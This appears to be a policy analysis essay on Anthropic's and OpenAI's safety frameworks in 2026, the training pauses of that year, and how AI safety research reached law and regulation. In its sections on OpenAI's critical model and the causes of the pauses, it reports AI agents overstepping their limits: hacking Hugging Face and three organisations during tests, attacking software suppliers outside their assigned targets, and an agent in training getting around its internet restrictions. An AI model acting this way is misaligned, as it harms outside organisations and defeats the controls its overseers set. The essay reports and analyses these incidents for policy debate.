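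### The charge of broken promises

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first and became more positive as they studied it. They reasoned that a company unable to meet its safeguards could pause and fall behind, invoke its escape clause and argue that its own models added little risk, or admit openly that it would not pause. They preferred the last option. They also valued the Risk Reports, because no other leading developer explained in a structured way why it had decided to proceed, or covered internal models.

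They still thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A real pause would get governments' attention in a way that a report admitting high risk would not. They also noted that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the public reports. It could at least have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

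*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, accepts that admitting the change early was better than breaking the policy later, but calls the change a broken promise. His best evidence is earlier statements by Anthropic employees. In the 2023 debate, the company's researcher Evan Hubinger told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear", and quoted the policy's words "we commit to pause". Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The prediction market that began in the 2023 debate, on whether the policy would ever force a pause, had fallen to about zero.

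The policy's text always allowed revisions, as Anthropic says in its defence, but Karnofsky himself accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a binding promise. People had relied on that promise when deciding whether to work for the company or support it. The charge is therefore largely fair, even if the revision was right. Habryka agreed. He called the old policy unworkable and wanted Anthropic to abandon it, but he also wanted the company to answer for having made it.

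Version 3.0 can be judged only on a short record. By April, Anthropic had launched its experimental security projects and finished an internal study of how it keeps data. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that by 6 October the company had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the results of its public reward programmes, ahead of its January 2027 target. These are real projects, but launching a project is an easy goal, and Anthropic assessed its own progress.

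The August Risk Report argues in eight claims that harm from misaligned models is unlikely, and lists ways the argument could be wrong. METR, an outside group, questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Hacking is a more serious gap. The old policy had kept cyber operations under assessment without making them a formal category, and Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 dropped them altogether. Yet Anthropic's most costly precaution that spring, limiting the release of Mythos, was a response to a danger for which its policy had no threshold. The decision supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act without a binding rule, but it is a poor result for a policy meant to name dangers in advance.

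### OpenAI's "critical" model

Since December 2023, OpenAI's framework had rated a model "critical" for hacking if it could, without human help, find and exploit serious flaws in many well-protected systems. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "high", one level below. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was critical, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI confirmed the critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and began releasing the model two days later.

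The release did not necessarily breach the framework, because the April 2025 revision, like the original, allowed work on a critical model to continue under adequate safeguards. OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers and made the public version refuse advanced requests. But OpenAI itself decided that these safeguards were adequate.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested an earlier version of Astra with those safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on software suppliers outside its assigned targets. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Public safety therefore depended heavily on the safeguards and on preventing theft of the weights.

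The August restrictions were the closest OpenAI came to acting on an if-then commitment, since it tightened its controls before it was sure of the rating. However, its own agents had attacked Hugging Face less than a month earlier. Anthropic's treatment of Mythos also suggests that OpenAI might have limited Astra's release even without a written threshold. The threshold more likely affected the timing, and it forced OpenAI to say publicly how dangerous it thought the model was.

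### What caused the pauses

Most of the interruptions in the summer and autumn followed incidents. In mid-July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, and on 20 July OpenAI realised that the agents were probably its own. In August it announced that it had paused for two weeks some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

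In July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI made its broadest pause after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run, and then all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* gives this account, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. In both accounts, the pause followed an incident. OpenAI promised to resume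 only when it was confident in additional safeguards, as METR had wanted, but no threshold written in advance is known to have required the pause.

Later that month OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In those tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks. The tests that stopped this release measured how the model behaved, whereas most framework thresholds concern what a model can do.

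On 30 November, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. He said the decision was not prompted by an incident or a credible concern about one. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, reports that Anthropic had raised the standards it must meet before training and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* adds that the delay may last longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. This is a different measure, because a company can stop releasing models while it trains the next one.

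A written threshold may have contributed. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy. The threshold for automated research is the most likely candidate, because the article also covers the Future of Life Institute's criticism of the race towards AI that can build itself. Under the policy, Anthropic promises better security, monitoring and alignment tests at that threshold, and Amodei's measures cover the same areas. But this evidence is weak, and the policy does not require a delay at that threshold unless one of its two conditions about rivals is also met.

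Outside pressure is another possible cause of the delay, which came shortly after Anthropic's stock market flotation. Amodei had been arguing publicly since September that the industry should slow down. Anthropic's shares were up 8 per cent after the announcement, so investors did not obviously object to it.

| Action | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|
| Anthropic activates ASL-3, May 2025 | Written threshold |
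| Anthropic limits Mythos, spring 2026 | Hacking ability, without a matching threshold |
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra, August 2026 | Written threshold, soon after an incident |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August 2026 | Incident |
| Anthropic halts some tests and training, August 2026 | Incident |
| OpenAI pauses training and use with tools, September 2026 | Incident |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Results of internal tests |
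| Anthropic delays pre-training, November 2026 | New internal standard; a threshold or outside pressure may have contributed |

The written thresholds mostly led to extra safeguards, while the longer stoppages had other causes. In February Karnofsky doubted that such a policy would make any leading company slow down significantly on its own. The six-week delay in November is at most a partial exception. Amodei called it substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. In April thezvi promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost, and six weeks is a borderline case.

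### Did Anthropic's change spread?

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything like the Risk Reports. Eleven had frameworks by then, many modelled on Anthropic's. But the idea that a company's safeguards should depend on what its rivals do had spread before 2026. In its February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind said its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field did the same. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both revisions followed a similar clause that Anthropic added in October 2024, but the three companies faced the same competition and may have arrived at the idea separately.

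After February 2026 the most visible changes were toward stricter safety rules. OpenAI said in August that it would rewrite its safety rules because of the Hugging Face attack. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry did not need to slow down. Any of these companies could have loosened its rules without citing version 3.0, but the summer's incidents gave them reasons to be stricter.

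If developers won't pause mainly because their rivals won't, the obvious remedy is a law that binds them all. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had done too little to promote one. In his November essay, Amodei called for regulators with the power to block the training, internal use or release of models that pose unacceptable risks. A draft bill from Anthropic leaked in the autumn, and thezvi objected that it would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

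## Which channels carried the ideas, and at what cost

Ideas from AI strategy research reached rule-makers by six main routes. Officials read published papers, researchers took jobs in government, and outside experts helped with drafting or testified. Donors paid for fellows in congressional offices. Companies adopted practices that legislators later copied into law.

The table rates how well public evidence documents each route. "Strong" means participants or the rule itself confirm that ideas travelled this way. "Partial" means a contact or recommendation is on record but its effect is unclear. "Weak" means the evidence is little more than timing or resemblance.

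| Route | Chip controls | US executive order | EU compute threshold | Company frameworks | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Posts inside the government or company | Strong | Partial | None found | Partial | None found |
| Help with drafting | None found | Strong | None found | Strong | Partial |
| Testimony | None found | Weak | None found | None found | None found |
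| Funded fellowships | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Company practice | None found | Partial | None found | Partial | Strong |

A route with a strong rating may still have had little effect on policy. RAND admits that it helped with the executive order, but outsiders do not know how much of RAND's wording is in the final text.

The effect of papers on the chip controls is hard to separate from the effect of government posts. Saif Khan recommended joint controls on chipmaking machines, then went to work for the administration that pursued them. His papers might have had little effect if he hadn't taken that job, which he might not have got without them.

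Fellowships drew some of the harshest criticism, but no public evidence shows that a fellow got an idea into any of these rules. Fellows may still have mattered, since explaining scaling laws to a senator in conversation leaves no document. Testimony probably mattered little to the executive order. Jeff Alstott presented his six recommendations to the Senate about six weeks before Biden signed the order, but RAND could give its drafts directly to the White House.

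### Why company practice travels well

Karnofsky (2026) argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that in the current political climate it is much easier for lawmakers to require something developers already do than something none of them does. In his experience, officials care enormously about whether a safety measure would slow the industry down. In 2023 he had hoped that if politicians took the risks seriously, voluntary practices would become the minimum for stricter laws. If they did not, he thought those practices might be the best protection available.

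The state laws fit this explanation, and Williams and Freund describe the frameworks as a foundation for regulation around the world. According to thezvi, Anthropic says its policy's successes include OpenAI and Google DeepMind writing frameworks and California and New York putting the idea into law.

Karnofsky's argument also helps explain what the laws left out. He concedes that legislators have not come close to requiring a pause or specific, ambitious safeguards. No company had stopped training for long because of a written threshold, so legislators had no such practice to copy. A law based on existing practice mostly changes the behaviour of developers who have fallen behind that practice.

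### Weiss and Kingdon on how research reaches policy

Scholars disagree about what it means for an official to "use" research. The National Academies' *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) compares two people who use evidence in very different ways: a CIA psychologist who wants to know what turns an angry, unemployed teenager into a terrorist, and a RAND economist who is designing a trial on class sizes.

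In the simplest account, an official starts with a question, looks for research, weighs it and applies it to a decision. Scholars call this direct or "instrumental" use. The researchers Davies and Nutley think their field has paid too much attention to it, according to the William T. Grant Foundation's *Learning More About How Research-Based Knowledge Gets Used*.

The sociologist Carol Weiss described a slower process, which she called the enlightenment function of research. Findings gradually change how officials understand a problem, and the officials may never know which study changed their minds. In a 1977 article quoted in *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*, Weiss wrote that officials use research less to find solutions "than to orient themselves to problems". *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) distinguishes seven kinds of use. One is political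 use, in which people cite research to support a position they already hold.

Anthropic's first scaling policy is the clearest case of research being used directly. The company was writing a safety policy, METR had a design for one, and the two worked on it together. The controls on chipmaking machines are nearly as clear a case, because CSET's researchers had identified the machines and which allies would have to join in refusing to export them.

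The idea of compute itself spread more slowly, as Weiss would expect. In 2016 the White House had barely discussed computing power, but by the end of 2023 officials in Washington and Brussels were writing rules with thresholds measured in FLOP. Nobody can attribute that change to a single paper, and comparing a paper's text with a rule's would not detect it. The table therefore probably understates the effect of published research.

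The state laws may include some political use. California's legislators gave credit when they described frameworks as an industry best practice, but they also made the bill harder for the industry to oppose.

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a different account in 1984, after interviewing people who worked on American health and transport policy. He found that problems, proposed solutions and political moods develop largely separately. Specialists work on their favourite solutions for years, often before anyone in power has a problem for them to solve. Then a crisis, an election or a deadline creates an opening, usually a short one, and the specialists attach their solution to the current problem.

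Biden's executive order fits Kingdon's account best. The White House needed to do something about advanced AI in 2023, and a few people already had a compute threshold to offer. The EU's negotiators also needed a way to single out the most powerful models before the Spanish presidency ended in December, and several thresholds had already been proposed. SB 53 is a third example, because the veto of SB 1047 led to an expert report that gave Senator Wiener an opening to propose a lighter bill.

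Almost any adopted policy looks in hindsight like a solution that was waiting for its moment, so a fairer test of Kingdon's account includes proposals that were ready and failed. Officials adopted export controls rather than verification in 2022, and reporting rather than licensing in 2023. In both cases they adopted the proposal they could carry out with existing powers. Kingdon also expected feasible proposals to do better, but feasibility seems to have mattered more here than the quality of the research.

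### What ChatGPT and rivalry with China made possible

Rivalry with China created the opportunity for the chip controls, and the arrival of a new administration in 2021 helped. ChatGPT appeared after the controls, so it cannot have created that opportunity.

ChatGPT mattered much more for the executive order and the EU threshold. It let politicians see for themselves what a general-purpose model could do. Researchers had already published the compute estimates a threshold would rely on, but there is little sign that legislators wanted a threshold until after ChatGPT appeared.

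The opening that ChatGPT created was also less durable. Trump revoked Biden's order but kept the chip controls in a looser form. Rivalry with China can also work against safety rules. Trump cited it as his reason for postponing his own testing order in May 2026.

### The argument over opportunity cost

Every channel used people and money that could have gone elsewhere. On 24 February 2026, Karnofsky defended Anthropic's new policy in a post on the forum LessWrong. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, argued that the safety community had made the wrong choice three years earlier.

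By Habryka's account, some people in 2023 wanted to tell politicians that AI was already advancing too fast. They favoured limits on training compute or other rules that would affect companies immediately. Others thought politicians were not ready for this and asked developers to make if-then commitments, which would require nothing drastic until a model became dangerous. Habryka estimated that about 60 per cent of the community's talent and funding moved into the second plan. METR and Apollo Research, which also evaluates models, were to develop the tests, while people in companies and governments worked on the commitments.

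Habryka considered the plan dead. He wrote that no clear tests existed and that the few developers who had made anything like an if-then commitment regretted it. He thought politicians had been more receptive to direct regulation, by which he meant measures that would slow development step by step, such as liability for harm, taxes on chips or a moratorium on new data centres. He did not mean a sudden global pause in 2023, which he had never thought feasible.

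Karnofsky replied that politicians had shown less interest than he had hoped in any way of slowing AI, and that this was an even stronger argument against campaigning for an immediate pause. He had seen support for reporting requirements above a compute threshold, but almost none for limiting the size of training runs. He thought a global pause in 2023 would have been a mistake, because researchers would have lost many chances to learn about safety and the risk of catastrophe would hardly have fallen.

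### How much effort went into if-then commitments

The available staff numbers do not support an estimate as high as 60 per cent. A public count from September 2025, based on organisations' websites, found about 1,100 full-time staff at AI safety organisations, 620 of them in technical research. METR had 31 staff, Apollo had 19, and the British government's AI Security Institute had 50 technical staff, so the groups that specialised in evaluations employed about 9 per cent of the total. Including all 489 people in governance and advocacy, many of whom worked on things other than if-then commitments, would raise the share to only 53 per cent.

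The count is crude because it lists one organisation twice and gives Anthropic only 40 safety researchers, which is probably too few. Habryka believed nearly half of the field's talent worked at Anthropic, and at first said most of the company's safety work revolved around its scaling policy. Habryka lowered his estimate to between 15 and 20 per cent of the company's work after Karnofsky objected. On those figures, Anthropic's work on the policy would have taken up at most about 10 per cent of the field's talent.

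Beth Barnes, who founded METR, disputed that her organisation had drained talent from the field. She wrote that only two or three of its employees had previously worked full-time on technical AI safety. Another commenter named 14 employees who had been part of the safety community for years. Barnes said she had not counted grant-making, policy work or student projects, and admitted that she had initially overstated her point. Her narrower claim may be right, but it does not fully address Habryka's view that the field was shorter of organisers and communicators than of technical researchers.

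The two sides also disagreed about what METR's work was for. Karnofsky pointed out that interest in evaluations came before if-then commitments and that evaluations have other uses. Barnes said METR's main aim was to make sure AI does not take the world by surprise. But in February 2025 Painter still described how METR's policy team helped set thresholds that would trigger stronger security. If-then commitments were clearly one reason for METR's work, though its tests would have been useful without them.

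Money is harder to trace. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, a smaller funder, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than double its 2024 total, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026).

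These totals give a sense of scale, but they combine too many kinds of work to confirm or refute Habryka's estimate. If each person cost $400,000, METR and Apollo together would have spent $20 million in 2025, about 6 per cent of what Coefficient Giving alone committed to this work that year.

### Whether the commitments failed

Habryka's claim that no company signed up to if-then commitments is too strong. Sixteen companies did so in Seoul, at least on paper, and Anthropic acted on its own commitment when it activated ASL-3 in 2025. OpenAI also acted on its commitment when it restricted GPT-6 Astra, six months after Habryka wrote.

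He was more accurate about pauses. Anthropic gave up most of its promise to stop unilaterally, and the American state laws do not require developers to stop at a threshold. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had defended the original policy in 2023, wrote in the comments that people should now put less faith in the plan. He said it had always depended on regulation, which he thought was extremely unlikely to follow.

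Hubinger was too pessimistic about frameworks in general, since California had already made them compulsory for its largest developers and New York had passed a similar law. He was much more accurate about the pause commitment. The companies' promises led to better safeguards, and then to laws requiring developers to publish and follow a framework, but not to the binding conditional halt that had persuaded many people to support those promises.

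### How much demand there was for direct restrictions

The law supports Karnofsky's claim that direct restrictions had even less success. By December 2026 neither Congress nor any of the three states with frontier AI laws had capped the size of training runs or required a licence to train a model. Habryka pointed to SB 1047, which would have exposed developers to lawsuits, and to proposals by Senator Bernie Sanders and others for a moratorium on data centres. He admitted that many of those proposals came from general fear of AI or from environmental concerns he considered confused.

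The closest thing to a fair comparison is between SB 1047 and SB 53. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, a lighter bill based on company frameworks. That favours Karnofsky's position, though SB 1047 had passed the legislature and needed only Newsom's signature to become law. SB 1047 also included a safety protocol much like a company framework, so it wasn't a pure example of Habryka's approach.

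The EU's rules are just as hard to assign to one side. Habryka counted the AI Act as direct regulation because its duties apply as soon as a model falls under it, while Karnofsky saw much of his own approach in the Code of Practice. The Act uses compute to decide which models to examine, and the Code uses capability tiers to decide what safeguards those models need. The American state laws also combine the two approaches, although Habryka recalled that supporters of scaling policies had once presented them as a more precise alternative to compute thresholds.

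A deeper problem with the comparison is that one plan received much more help than the other. If 100 people spend three years promoting frameworks and 20 promote liability, a larger number of framework laws does not show that politicians preferred frameworks. Habryka similarly wrote that political support takes time to build. Since February, there has also been more demand for direct restrictions than Karnofsky described. Trump loyalists and Dario Amodei have called for the government to be able to block powerful models. But these calls came after the Mythos model and, in Amodei's case, a summer of incidents, so they do not show that an earlier campaign would have succeeded.

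### Researchers and advocates

Habryka's argument overlaps with a complaint that the field produces too many papers and too few people to promote them. *An Activist View of AI Governance* estimates that there are three governance researchers for every advocate. It argues that most of the researchers' work is too abstract to help in politics and that good ideas do not spread by themselves. A later essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, puts the ratio in the United States at about 3.6 to one. It also says that in 2023 industry met with the European Commission about AI seven times as often as civil society did. It found the word "takeover" in only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI.

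The first of these estimates comes from someone who was raising money for an advocacy organisation, and a ratio alone cannot show what the right balance is. But the 2025 staff count gives a similar picture. Of the 489 people it lists in non-technical work worldwide, only 79 are at groups it classes as advocacy organisations.

This gives Habryka a better argument than his 60 per cent estimate does. There were so few advocates that if 50 people, as many as worked at METR and Apollo together, had gone into advocacy instead, the number of advocates would have risen by more than 60 per cent. Many of those people were engineers who might have made poor lobbyists, and there would have been fewer independent tests of AI models. But a few dozen suitable people could have made a noticeable difference in 2023, when Congress was holding hearings and had not yet settled on an approach.

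The chip controls and the executive order suggest that the number of advocates matters less than whether a few of them have access to the right officials. Only a handful of people advanced either policy, and most of them had written research first. An advocate for licensing in 2023 would have had to persuade a majority in Congress, a much larger group. A bigger campaign might have improved the chances of a licensing law without making it likely.

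Money is now less of a constraint on doing both. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI safety work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Independent money for advocacy is still harder to find, because American charities face legal limits on lobbying and cannot support candidates.
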